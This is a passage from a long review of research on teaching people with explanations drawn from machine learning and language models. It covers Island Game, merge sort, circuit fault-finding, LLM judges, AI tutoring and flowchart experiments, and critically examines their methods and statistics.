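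The researchers translated these rules into text and pictures, with some manual adjustments. During training, a participant chose between two moves. The explanation then showed the boards that would follow the correct move, with comments such as "You obtain 2 pairs (Water, Fish) and opponent has no pair". Beside these, it showed a sequence for the wrong move, with comments such as "Not enough pair(s)". The experiment therefore tested the researchers' wording and layout along with MIPlain's rules. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) later replaced the handmade templates with language models.

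### The trials

Everyone learned the rules of the game and what a pair is. They then took a pre-test of 15 positions, five each for wins in one, two and three moves, before answering the nine training questions. Both groups found out which moves were correct, but only the machine-taught group saw the explanations. The post-test used rotated and flipped versions of the pre-test positions, so it didn't test people on new kinds of problem.

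The researchers analysed only the 58 of 90 Mechanical Turk workers whose pre-test scores were within one standard deviation of the average, with 29 in each group. This excluded people who had little room to improve and people who may have struggled with the interface. The selection used only scores from before the training, so it should not have favoured either group, but the results apply only to people whose initial skill was near average.

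The two groups started at similar levels. After training, the machine-taught group did better than the self-learners on win-in-two positions (p = 0.028). The groups did not differ significantly on win-in-one positions. On win-in-three positions, the machine-taught group got worse (p = 0.005).

It is unclear whether that last p-value compares the machine-taught group with its own pre-test or with the self-learners. Only a comparison with the self-learners would show a negative explanatory effect. The researchers may have meant that one, since they conclude that people did significantly worse than with unaided learning. They also tested three kinds of position, so a standard correction for multiple tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. At that threshold, the harm would still be significant but the benefit would not.

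A second sample of 13 students at the University of Bamberg adds almost no evidence. Several dropped out during the experiment, and after the same kind of selection, seven machine-taught students and two self-learners remained. The researchers found no significant effect, yet they also cite the students' results as evidence of harm on win-in-three positions.

The 13 students and 30 of the Turk workers also described the strategy behind six of their own moves. The researchers graded each description from 0 to 4 by how well it matched the machine's rule, and counted grades 3 and 4 as high quality. The table shows how many descriptions of win-in-two and win-in-three moves were high quality.

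| Group | Win in two | Win in three |
|---|---|---|
| Turk workers, self-learning | 1 of 33 | 0 of 29 |
| Turk workers, machine-taught | 2 of 37 | 0 of 29 |
| Students, self-learning | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Students, machine-taught | 9 of 23 | 0 of 19 |

Ai and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved descriptions of win-in-two moves. The evidence from the Turk workers is one extra good answer, and only four self-learning students contributed to the other comparison. The grading also favours people who think like the program, because a grade of 3 requires mentioning the parts of the rule in the order the program uses them. Someone with a different but sound strategy would score badly. Still, asking people to state the strategy after the lesson improved on the chemistry experiment.

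### The cognitive window

The researchers explain their results with what they call a cognitive window, meaning that an explanation can help people only if its rules are small enough to learn and easy enough to apply mentally. Michie had proposed a similar "human window" for programs with the right balance between how much a person has to remember and how much they have to compute.

The limit on size treats a learner as someone searching through possible rules. Each clause, or single if-then rule, comes from a template with blanks for predicates. Suppose there are m templates and p predicates, and each clause has one conclusion and at most j conditions. There are then at most m × p^(1+j) ways to write a clause. For n clauses, the number of possibilities is

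B = m^n × p^((1+j)n)

where n is the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can comprehend. If the machine's rules come from a larger space than B, the researchers conjecture that the explanatory effect will be negative.

MIPlain had four templates with at most two conditions each, and the researchers counted two predicates, one for moves and one for pairs. That gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possible clauses. They set the limit at two clauses for the Turk workers (B = 32² = 1,024) and four for the students (B = 32⁴ = 1,048,576).

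The limit on mental work counts the symbols that a person has to keep in mind while applying a rule. An unknown costs 1, a constant costs as many points as it has characters, and a statement costs 1 plus the cost of its parts. A noughts and crosses board costs 10, one for the board and nine for its squares. To find a legal move, a player has to hold:

- the question, which costs 12 (1 for "move", 10 for the current board and 1 for the unknown new board);
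- the answer, which costs 21 (1 for "move" and 10 for each of the two boards);
- the fact that the search succeeded, which costs 1.

The total is 34. The researchers compare the work needed to apply the machine's rules with the work needed to apply a basic solution that uses as few predicates as possible. Here the basic solution is the program MIGO learned, which uses only legal moves and won boards. If the machine's rules take at least as much work as the basic solution, the researchers conjecture that the rules won't help, so the explanatory effect will be zero or negative.

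The win-in-two rule has two clauses, which is within both groups' limits. It also saves work, because a player only has to count the pairs on one board. Without the idea of a pair, she has to imagine each reply by the opponent and check whether she could still win. If four squares are empty after her move, she must consider four replies, with up to three finishing moves after each.

The win-in-three rule also takes less effort to apply than the basic solution, but it is too large. Written in full, it includes the win-in-two rule and has seven clauses, which makes its size 32⁷, or about 34 billion. The table compares the rules with the Mechanical Turk workers' results.

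| Rule | Clauses | Cost compared with basic solution | Conjecture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one | 1 | Same | No benefit | No significant difference |
| Win in two | 2 | Lower | Benefit possible | Better (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three | 7 | Lower | Harm | Worse (p = 0.005) |

The conjecture covers only failure and doesn't predict that a rule within both limits will help, so the match is less impressive than it looks. The limit on size is also simpler than the formula for B makes it seem. The templates and predicates are the same for every rule here, so comparing 34 billion with a million amounts to comparing seven clauses with four.

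The limit on mental work has a different problem, which is that self-learners could also have counted pairs. Both groups learned about pairs before the pre-test, and the interface put the player's own pairs in bold. If self-learners did count pairs, the basic solution is a poor description of what the control group did.

### Teaching people to sort

Ai and colleagues suggested teaching complex ideas in smaller pieces, which might make the seven-clause rule easier to learn. Their follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested whether the order of the pieces matters.

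The task was merge sort, a method for putting items in order. It treats each item as a row of one and keeps merging rows until a single row remains. To merge two ordered rows, it repeatedly compares the first item left in each and moves the smaller one to a new row. For example, 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1 first becomes (4, 6), (2, 5) and (1, 3), then (2, 4, 5, 6) and (1, 3), and finally (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6).

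The researchers disguised the numbers as fruits, whose weights participants could compare only with a balance scale. They recruited 124 Mechanical Turk workers and analysed the 79 who scored within one standard deviation of the average on a reasoning test. There were four groups:

| | With explanations of merging | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Merging taught first | 20 people | 20 people |
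| Sorting taught first | 20 people | 19 people |

The explanations came from rules that an inductive logic programming (ILP) system had learned. Nobody received explanations of sorting, because they would have introduced merging too early to the groups that learned sorting first.

Participants scored points based on the Spearman's rank correlation between their order and the correct one. This is 1 for a perfect match, around 0 for no relationship and −1 for a perfect reversal. For example, the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 has only one number out of place and scores 0.657. The researchers made negative values positive and halved them, to give some credit to participants who sorted the fruits in reverse.

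People who learned merging first scored significantly higher on sorting (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). The researchers attribute this to having less left to work out once you know how to merge. Their ILP system needed five clauses to describe sorting from scratch but only three when it could use merging as a single step, which makes the space of possible programs smaller.

However, all four groups took the sorting test last. People who learned merging first went from sorting practice to the sorting test with only a short break. The others had merging practice and a merging test in between, so their sorting practice was less fresh. The researchers acknowledge that such effects are hard to rule out. Testing every group on sorting immediately after sorting practice would have helped separate the two explanations.

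The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores, and there was no evidence that they increased the benefit of learning merging first.

The researchers also compared the order in which people weighed the fruits with known sorting algorithms. In the group that learned merging first with explanations, the number of people who used something like quick sort at least once rose from 7 in practice to 13 in the test. Quick sort is an efficient method that divides the items around a chosen one. In the group that learned merging first without explanations, the number using something like merge sort rose from 2 to 9. Both increases were statistically significant, and the researchers describe them as novices rediscovering efficient algorithms.

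But the test had eight questions and the practice session had four, so people had twice as many chances to use each method in the test. Someone with a 17.5% chance of using quick sort on each question would use it at least once in 54% of four-question sessions and 79% of eight-question sessions. The share of answers resembling quick sort rose only from 17.5% to 23.8%. The rise for merge sort, from 2.5% to 10%, is more interesting, but it happened in the group that saw no explanations. The researchers also highlighted whichever method had increased most in each group, so these results are best treated as exploratory.

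### Does the window predict harm?

For the Island Game, the researchers used the size limit to explain the harm after the fact. They set the limits of two and four clauses from how much of the win-in-three rule the same samples of people managed to describe in writing. They then counted the harm on win-in-three positions as confirmation that exceeding the limit does harm.

This isn't completely circular, because people who can't describe a rule don't necessarily play worse than people who never saw it. The researchers think the harm came from learning only part of the rule. For instance, a player might remember to make one pair but forget to check what happens after the opponent blocks it. The researchers could have checked the moves for this by counting how many of the machine-taught group's mistakes followed the first part of the rule but not the rest.

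The limit on mental work does allow predictions in advance, because it depends only on the programs. In the merge sort study, the machine's merging rules were already the basic solution, so the researchers predicted that explaining them would not improve merging. The study found no detectable improvement, but this is weak support for the prediction. With about 40 people on each side of the comparison, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Easy questions or poor explanations would also have produced no difference.

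The merge sort study also raises a problem for the size limit, though the researchers do not discuss this problem. The merging program has three clauses, so if the two-clause limit for the earlier Turk workers also applied to the workers in this study, the explanations should have harmed their merging, but average scores hardly changed. The limit may vary between samples or tasks, and the researchers say that it depends on the population. If so, an experimenter who wants to predict harm has to measure the limit first, using different rules from the ones she plans to teach, and nobody did that in either study.

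## Explanations written by language models

The explanations in the Island Game and merge sort studies came from templates that researchers wrote by hand, so each new subject would need new templates. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer, Schmid and Muggleton) used language models to write the explanations instead, and tested whether people who received them learned more than a control group who learned on their own without them.

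The skill taught was choosing an informative test. In each problem, an electrical circuit contains exactly one faulty gate. Current flows from batteries along cables, through numbered gates, to a lightbulb. A working gate passes current on only if all its incoming cables supply it. The faulty gate passes on nothing, so the bulb goes out. To look for the fault, a person can add power at a labelled cable. If the bulb lights up, the fault is before that cable, and if it stays dark, the fault is after it.

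### Scoring a test by what it rules out

Participants only had to choose the first test for each problem. A test divides the possible faults into two groups, and its result shows which group contains the real one. If p is the smaller group's share of the possible faults, the score is

score = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is the binary entropy of the split, which measures how much information the test gives on average. It is 1 for an even split and 0 for a test that can't rule anything out.

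Suppose any of eight gates could be faulty. A test that divides them 4 and 4 has p = 0.5 and scores 1, because it leaves four gates to check whatever the result. A test that divides them 1 and 7 has p = 0.125 and scores 0.375 + 0.169 = 0.54. It might find the fault immediately, but seven times out of eight it leaves seven gates to check.

| Split of eight gates | Score | Gates left on average |
|---|---|---|
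| 4 and 4 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.95 | 4.25 |
| 2 and 6 | 0.81 | 5 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.54 | 6.25 |

Some circuits have no test that splits the gates evenly, so the researchers rescaled the scores to give the best available test a score of 1. If the best split were 3 and 5, a split of 1 and 7 would score 0.54 ÷ 0.95 = 0.57.

This scoring gives partial credit to people who nearly find the best test, but it is very generous. If the eight gates were in a straight row, someone who picked at random from the seven cables between them would average 0.80. Even a perfect lesson could then add only 0.20. The real circuits were more varied and participants could answer "I don't know", so the room for improvement may have been larger. Reporting how often each group chose the best test would still have been useful.

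### From programs to lessons

The ILP system Hopper learned five small programs, each from a single circuit. The first program identifies gates whose current can reach the bulb only through a given point. The second uses the first to divide the gates into two groups for a given test. The other three count the groups, find the most balanced pair and return the test that produces it.

Two language models trained on computer code translated the programs into plain English. A third model, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then turned the translations into a lesson for people with no technical background. LLM judges scored many versions of each lesson. The researchers read the top-scoring quarter and chose one version for each of three learning tasks, putting technical correctness ahead of the scores.

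The final lesson teaches people to choose the most balanced test. An expert's version is 38 words long and ends with the advice to choose the test "for which the smaller group is largest". The pipeline's version contains the same rule but is about 320 words long and introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder". The prompt required a new name for every relevant program, so readers had to learn four names for a task that is essentially counting two groups and comparing the counts.

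The pipeline's second lesson, on working out which gates a test shows to be working, has a more serious problem. It treats every gate that doesn't rely solely on the test cable for power as possibly faulty "regardless of C's test outcome", where C is the test cable. In a straight row, that includes all the gates before the cable, but according to the study's instructions, those gates certainly work if the bulb stays dark. The researchers judged that this version correctly described the learned strategy, and they rejected other high-scoring versions for ignoring the circuit's structure. Participants saw the right answers during the learning phase, so some may have noticed the contradiction and ignored the text.

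### The trial

The researchers recruited 150 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They excluded six who averaged more than two minutes per problem, which left 144:

- 40 self-learners, who got feedback on their answers but no explanations;
- 62 people who also read the pipeline's explanations;
- 42 people who also read the expert's explanations.

Both groups that received explanations also saw extra highlighting in the feedback, so comparing either group with the self-learners measures the combined effect of the text and the highlighting. The difference between the two groups with explanations is due to the text.

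After the lessons, everyone answered 15 questions, five in each of three settings. The first setting was the circuits they had studied. The other two, in random order, were a system of water pipes with one clog and an ordered list in which they had to find a number. The pipes work much like the circuits, and the best first step in the list is to check near the middle. The pipe and list questions tested whether people could apply the strategy to problems that looked different.

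The researchers had committed in advance to comparing all three groups in each setting with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which uses the ranks of people's scores. They found no significant difference for circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41), and therefore no evidence that the explanations helped.

The explanations may still have had an effect. With 40 self-learners and 62 pipeline readers, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, so the trial would probably have detected a gain of 0.6 standard deviations but could easily have missed one of 0.3.

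A test can also miss a difference because it is too easy. In *Exploring the Value of Diverse LLM Explanations in Introductory Programming* (2026), students answered over 87% of multiple-choice questions correctly in every condition, with little difference between varied and generic explanations written by a language model. On open-ended questions, those who read the varied explanations did 7.74% better.

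### The people who started well

To look for effects within subgroups, the researchers then split participants at the median of first-trial performance into a stronger group of 56 and a weaker group of 88. In the stronger group, the expert's readers did better on circuits than the self-learners (p = 0.046, a difference of 1.08 standard deviations) and the pipeline's readers (p = 0.038, 0.97 standard deviations). The pipeline's readers did not differ significantly from the self-learners (p = 0.75).

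These differences are large but very uncertain. If the 56 people were spread across the conditions in the same proportions as the full sample, the comparison included about 16 expert readers and 16 self-learners. The data would then be compatible with a true difference of about 0.3 to 1.8 standard deviations. The uneven split also suggests that many people tied at the median, so a slightly different cutoff could have moved many of them.

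The timing of the split is a bigger concern. The trial questions came after the lessons, and the researchers describe no earlier test of ability. A good explanation could therefore have helped some people enter the stronger group, which would make the stronger groups from different conditions hard to compare. The researchers found no significant imbalance between conditions (p = 0.38), but that doesn't rule out the problem.

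Further splits gave less consistent results. For lists, the expert text helped strong starters who spent longer reading. For pipes, it seemed to help strong starters who read quickly, but only on difficult questions, and the difference from self-learners just missed significance (p = 0.052). Halving the group of 56 again would leave perhaps eight people in each group for some comparisons. With so many ways to divide people and questions, some large differences would probably appear by chance. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and the results are best treated as a reason to run another trial with a proper pre-test.

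### Whether length was the problem

Ai and colleagues suspect that the pipeline's explanations were too complex for the task, which fits their idea of a cognitive window. This is plausible because the expert's explanations were much shorter. But the second lesson's error could also explain the lack of benefit. To test length alone, they could have given a third group a shortened version of the pipeline's text with any mistakes corrected.

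Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, found that guidance from a language model worked better than guidance from experts. They asked people with no maths tutoring experience to reply to children's mistakes. The analysis included 456 people, who had received either no guidance or one of four kinds. The most successful guidance was extracted by GPT-4o from 320 tutoring conversations that included experts' replies. People who read it came closer to the quality of expert replies than people who read a framework based on interviews with four expert tutors, by 0.517 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (p < 0.01).

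GPT-4o's guidance helped even though it had at least eight steps and the experts' had three. However, two of the experts' steps offered ten options each, which may have made their framework harder to use.

GPT-4o scored the replies in the paper's first experiment and apparently did so here too, rating them for usefulness and caring. The advantage of GPT-4o's guidance over the experts' framework was statistically significant for caring but not for usefulness (p = 0.646). The guidance included separate steps for acknowledging the student's effort and giving encouragement, so its readers may have learned to include what GPT-4o scores highly. The experiment did not test whether children would learn more from these readers' replies.

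### What an LLM judge's score means

In the circuit study, three judges (DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini) scored each explanation from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. A judge that gives credit for depth and detail may favour long answers, even though the instructions for writing the explanations asked for concise text.

The LLM judges preferred the pipeline's explanations to the handmade templates from the Island Game and merge sort studies (p < 0.001). The researchers conclude that the judges failed to predict what people would learn. The evidence for this is indirect, because no comparison includes both the judges' scores and people's results for the same pair of explanations. For the Island Game and merge sort, no participants learned from the pipeline's explanations. For circuits, people read both the pipeline's and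 the expert's explanations, but the judges used the expert's as reference answers, and the reported scores compare only model-written explanations.

The trial does support the narrower conclusion that a high score from an LLM judge doesn't guarantee that an explanation will help. The pipeline's lessons all came from the top-scoring quarter and showed no detectable benefit over no explanation. The judges also missed errors. One explanation advised people to count the gates before and after a test along a single path, which doesn't work in general once a circuit branches. DeepSeek R1 gave it 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave it 6 and o3-mini gave it 9. DeepSeek R1 had written that explanation, but o3-mini had written none of them, so a preference for its own work can't explain the highest score.

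An LLM judge's score is also different from a person's subjective judgement. The researchers report no participant ratings, so we don't know whether readers found the long explanations clearer, more useful or more tiring than the short ones.

Replacing the LLM judges with human raters would not necessarily have solved the problem, because people might well have liked the explanations. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), longer explanations tended to get higher ratings from both people (a correlation of 0.458) and language models (0.506). The kind of explanation people liked most described users' preferences and the workings of the recommender in ways that could not have been correct.

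Ratings and performance sometimes agree. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared kinds of support for people answering questions from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam. Explanations from a language model got the highest ratings for clarity and led to the highest accuracy, 72.5%, compared with 55.5% for expert explanations. But people had the AI's help while they answered, so their accuracy doesn't show what they could have done without it.

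### Better questions and better stand-ins

The question researchers ask an LLM judge can matter a great deal. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), language models explained why they had denied a request, and a program could check whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. When asked whether the reasons were correct, three LLM judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings were barely related to whether changing the named facts would work. Across pairs of one explanation that would work and one that wouldn't, the judges rated the first higher only 56% to 62% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance is 50%.

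When the researchers asked whether acting on the explanation would succeed, the figure rose to 97% for GPT-6 Luna and 92% for Gemma-4-31B, but only to 67% for Qwen3.8-27B. They could tell which judges to trust only because they had an exact check. The equivalent check for an explanation meant to teach people is to test people who have read it.

A stand-in can also use the explanation instead of rating it. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) gave 30 university students and the language model o3 written strategies for chess puzzles. Some strategies came from a chess manual for children, and o3 wrote the others with access to a chess engine's analysis. The students used the text while playing, so the study measured how well they could follow a strategy rather than whether they learned one.

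The score was the engine's estimate of the player's winning chances at the end of the puzzle. In the harder version of the test, the engine tried up to three replies at each turn and continued with the one the player handled worst. In the easier version, it always played its own best reply. The best possible score was 0.722 in both.

| Player and test | No text | Human-written text | Text by o3 |
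|---|---|---|---|
| Students, harder test | 0.437 | 0.531 | 0.513 |
| o3, harder test | 0.387 | 0.588 | 0.619 |
| Students, easier test | 0.452 | 0.573 | 0.604 |
| o3, easier test | 0.480 | 0.646 | 0.722 |

On the harder test, students did slightly better with the human-written text, and o3 did better with its own. Cui and colleagues infer from this that people and language models benefit from different descriptions. The evidence is weak, because the students' scores differed by only 0.018 between the two texts and varied by about 0.12 between students. More importantly, both kinds of text helped the students, and which one was better depended on how the opponent played. A text that covers only the expected moves can seem better than it is if the opponent makes only those moves.

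### Taking the model away

To find out what someone has learned from a language model, an experimenter has to remove the model before the test. *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (2025) does this with a framework named KITE, in a study of 118 people. Participants first worked out an approach to a problem with a model, then tried to solve it alone. In the second stage, the model could help only through what the person had understood or at least remembered. People who worked with more capable models were generally more successful, but there were notable exceptions, which suggest that solving a problem and explaining it are partly separate skills.

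One limitation is that people solved the same problem they had discussed, so they could have remembered a plan for it without being able to solve a new one. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tested people on new problems instead. Beginners at the board game Othello finished a partly played game with help from a GPT-5.5 coach, then finished two other games alone. The coach always had access to the best next move and could explain it or just tell the player what it was. A control group of 100 played all three games without help, which helps account for what people learn by playing on their own.

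The 111 people with the coach finished the first game with 27.26 of the 64 discs on average, compared with 21.52 for the control group. In the later games, their advantage was only 0.25 discs (95% confidence interval −0.58 to 1.09), so any average benefit from this one session was probably small. Yet after playing alone, they rated their own success higher than the control group did (2.95 compared with 2.51, p = 0.007).

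People who more often explained their own thinking to the coach tended to do better later without it (a correlation of 0.36), and those who more often asked for the answer tended to do worse (−0.22). The people who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages beat the control group by 1.78 discs. But participants chose how to talk to the coach, and people who like to reason through a position might have improved anyway. Measured differences in initial skill did not explain the pattern, but the only measures were self-rated ability and one opening move with a confidence rating. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) also found that results depended on the user in political conversations, where longer chats were associated with greater knowledge gains mainly among people who felt confident about engaging with politics.

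Help can also leave people worse off. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fractions, either alone or with GPT-5 available for the first 12 problems. Those with GPT-5 lost it without warning for the last three problems, on which they did worse and were less persistent than people who had worked alone throughout. They could type "answer?" and receive a solution, so the experiment tested access to a chatbot more than explanations. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied help without explanations, from a simulated assistant that revealed parts of the answer to logic puzzles. People with cheap access to it improved less than people without it, but the evidence was weak (one-sided p < 0.10).

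The most encouraging result comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), a randomised experiment with 211 undergraduates. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay, and only some were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the control group scored 56.3%, and students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the control group scored 50.0%, and the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead.

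The gain after a week was 0.21 standard deviations. With about 105 students in each group, an unadjusted difference would have a standard error of about 0.14 standard deviations, so the lasting benefit is less certain than the immediate one. Adjusting for students' earlier knowledge could make the estimate more precise. Contractor and Reyes also cite a contrary result from Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI.

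The subject matter may explain part of the difference from the Othello study. Contractor and Reyes tested facts and concepts, which a student can learn by reading a good explanation. An Othello player has to recognise when a principle applies and work out its consequences on a new board, which is closer to what people need to do to use a game-playing agent's knowledge.

Contractor and Reyes found that the benefits lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. This fits the pattern in Othello, but students again chose how to use the AI. Only 9% of the AI users, about seven people, relied on it mainly to do the work.

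## Flowcharts and tips drawn from reinforcement learning agents

A strategy learned in one game can be useful in another. In Pac-Man, the player can kill ghosts after collecting a power-up, and the general strategy of collecting an item to defeat an enemy works in many games. Vadakattu, Blom and Pearce (2023), in *Strategy Extraction in Single-agent Games*, therefore treat strategies as a portable form of knowledge. They define a strategy as a partial sequence of events that leads to an event of interest, such as killing a ghost. The sequence leaves out details that would be useless elsewhere, such as individual steps through the maze. Vadakattu and colleagues want artificial agents to reuse these strategies, whereas Krishnan and colleagues synthesize strategies to help human players improve.

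### Finding strategies in recorded games

Vadakattu and colleagues trained agents on simple versions of Pac-Man, Bank Heist and a dungeon game. To find strategies for killing a ghost, their method takes 100 recordings in which the trained agent killed one and 100 in which an agent moving at random did not. If the unsuccessful recordings are longer on average, the method cuts them down to similar lengths. It then gives each kind of event a likelihood of belonging to a strategy:

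likelihood = share of successful recordings with the event − share of unsuccessful recordings with the event

If the agent collects a power-up in 100% of successful recordings and 20% of unsuccessful ones, the likelihood for that event is 0.8. Moving happens in all recordings, so its likelihood is 0. The method deletes it because it scores below the 0.1 threshold.

The method next groups the successful recordings by the events they contain, so that killing a monster with a gun and killing one with a sword can become separate strategies. Within each group, it compares the shortest recording with each of the others using a modified version of the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to find similar stretches of DNA. The algorithm finds events that occur in the same order in both recordings, giving more weight to those with a high likelihood. These shared events become a candidate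 strategy.

The method found the strategy of collecting a power-up and then killing a ghost in all 50 runs. In the dungeon, the player needs only a key to unlock the door, but the method found "collect key, unlock door" in just 68% of runs. In every run, it found a longer strategy that also included collecting a sword and killing a monster, probably because the trained agent earned points for all of these things and a random agent rarely managed them. An event can therefore get a high likelihood because competent agents tend to make it happen, even if it doesn't help unlock the door.

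The only evidence that the strategies are plausible is that the researchers themselves judged them reasonable or expected. Finding the same strategy in many runs shows that the method is consistent, but not that the strategy is correct or that anybody could use it. Even the power-up strategy leaves out the requirement that Pac-Man reach the ghost within five moves of collecting the power-up. A beginner who followed the strategy literally might collect the power-up with no ghost nearby and waste it. Vadakattu and colleagues did not test the strategies on people, so we don't know how many beginners would fill in the missing detail themselves.

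### From a planning strategy to a flowchart

In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2020) tested people. They extracted strategies for planning, which means deciding what to find out before acting and when to stop looking.

In their game, a monkey climbs a tree along one of six paths, each three steps long. The tree has twelve positions, each hiding a reward or a loss. Before choosing a path, the player can click on positions to reveal their values, paying $1 for each. The final score is the sum of the values on the chosen path minus the fees. The game has three versions with different possible values.

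| Version | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | ±2 or ±4 | ±4 or ±8 | ±24 or ±48 |
| Decreasing | ±24 or ±48 | ±4 or ±8 | ±2 or ±4 |
| Constant | ±5 or ±10 | ±5 or ±10 | ±5 or ±10 |

The researchers calculated the best clicking strategy for each version with dynamic programming, an exact method, so in these experiments no agent learned by trial and error. This makes no difference to their algorithm, AI-Interpret, which needs only demonstrations of a strategy and can get them from a trained agent in the same way. It works as follows:

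1. Run the strategy 64 times and record each click, along with what the player knew at the time.
2. Describe each click with a long list of true-or-false statements, such as whether the position is on the highest level. The researchers' vocabulary generated 14,206 of these.
3. Group clicks with similar descriptions into clusters (18 or 23, depending on the version) and ignore any cluster with less than 2.5% of the clicks.
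4. Score each cluster by how well a logical rule can describe it, multiplied by the cluster's share of all the clicks.
5. Search for a short rule that fits all the remaining clusters. If none earns at least about 70% of the original strategy's reward, drop the cluster with the lowest score and search again.

Dropping clusters lets AI-Interpret ignore odd behaviour that would complicate the rule. Skirzyński and colleagues compared it with two simpler methods on 12 test problems. AI-Interpret found an acceptable rule in every run. A method that had to account for all the demonstrations succeeded in 27% of runs, and one that discarded demonstrations at random succeeded in 38%.

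The rule consists of alternatives joined by "or", each made up of conditions joined by "and", so it can be drawn as a decision tree. For each version, the researchers chose the smallest of four candidate trees and translated its conditions by hand into questions such as "Is it on the highest level among unobserved nodes?" They revised the wording after pilot experiments. People therefore learned from the researchers' wording as well as the algorithm's rule, as in the Island Game.

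The resulting flowcharts give this advice:

- **Increasing:** click third-step positions until you find a 48, then choose a path.
- **Decreasing:** click all three first-step positions, then choose a path.
- **Constant:** click first- and second-step positions on the most promising path until you find a 10, then click the two third-step positions above it. Stop if the best path goes through the 10, and otherwise carry on looking.

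Someone who followed the flowcharts exactly would earn 98%, 94% and 75% of the best possible average score, respectively.

### The flowchart experiments

Skirzyński and colleagues tested each flowchart in a separate experiment with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. Participants played ten test rounds, with or without the flowchart. The researchers measured the score each player could expect given the values they had revealed, so luck in the unrevealed positions did not affect the measure. They also measured click agreement, the proportion of a player's clicks that matched the flowchart, counting missing clicks as mismatches.

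| Version | People without and with chart | Median agreement | Mean score | Score for following the chart exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 78 and 79 | 46.6% → 74.1% | 28.41 → 34.47 | 39.17 |
| Decreasing | 70 and 76 | 44.7% → 65.7% | 22.75 → 24.02 | 28.47 |
| Constant | 60 and 59 | 33.5% → 54.0% | 4.17 → 5.95 | 7.03 |

Agreement was significantly higher with the flowchart in all three versions (p < 0.001). Scores were significantly higher in the increasing and constant versions (p < 0.001) but not in the decreasing version (p = 0.14), where people already tend to check the nearest rewards first. The flowchart group closed 56% of the gap between the control group and perfect use of the chart in the increasing version, 62% in the constant version and 22% in the decreasing version.

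The researchers interpret click agreement as a measure of how well people understood the strategy. But the flowchart group could use the chart throughout the test, was told to follow it, and earned a bonus for doing so. The control group was told to get a high score and earned a bonus for that. Agreement therefore measured whether people could follow the chart, as in *ReShap*, and whether they were willing to.

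In the decreasing version, understanding the game could reduce agreement. Suppose a player's first click reveals a 48. No other first step can be better, so clicking the remaining two would waste $2, but following the flowchart requires clicking them anyway. If she always stopped after finding a 48, the game's rules imply that she would average about 29.2 points per round, compared with 28.5 for following the chart exactly. Her click agreement would be only about 77%, and she would earn a smaller bonus than someone who followed the chart without thinking.

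A fourth experiment, with 440 people across the three versions, compared the flowcharts with feedback on performance. After each round, the feedback group learned whether their first move had been towards the best path, and had to wait if it hadn't. The median score was 20.10 with flowcharts and 14.25 with feedback. People with flowcharts scored significantly higher in the increasing and constant versions, but the two groups did not differ detectably in the decreasing version (p = 0.937).

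Skirzyński and colleagues go too far in concluding that flowcharts work better than the usual way of training people. The feedback group got feedback on which way to move, but the flowcharts taught people to choose which positions to check. Feedback on the clicks people made to check positions would have been a fairer comparison. The feedback group also had to rely on what they had learned, while the flowchart group still had the chart.

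The four experiments showed that people make better decisions while using a flowchart. This is useful in itself, because a doctor, for example, can keep a flowchart on the wall. But none of the experiments tested people after taking the flowchart away, so they don't show that people acquired a skill. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021), which uses a variant of AI-Interpret to describe how people plan, nevertheless cites this work as showing that flowcharts can improve people's planning skills.

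### Choosing one tip

A flowchart is meant to convey a whole strategy, including the parts people already know. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025) instead looked for the most useful thing people were not already doing.

Their participants managed a virtual kitchen with three workers, who had to prepare four burgers as quickly as possible. For each burger, the workers had to chop the meat, cook it and plate it, in that order. The workers took different numbers of time steps for each job.

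| Worker | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Players didn't see these times in advance and had to discover them by assigning jobs. They also had to decide whether to give an idle worker a job they do slowly or wait for a more suitable one. According to the researchers, the fastest possible time is 20 steps with all three workers and 34 without the chef.

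To choose a tip, the researchers first recorded people playing without advice and trained an agent to play well. They then estimated a quantity written Q(*s*, *a*), which is the total reward from taking action *a* in situation *s* and playing as well as the agent from then on. Each time step costs one point, so a difference of 3 in Q means three steps saved. The value of a tip is the average over the recorded games of

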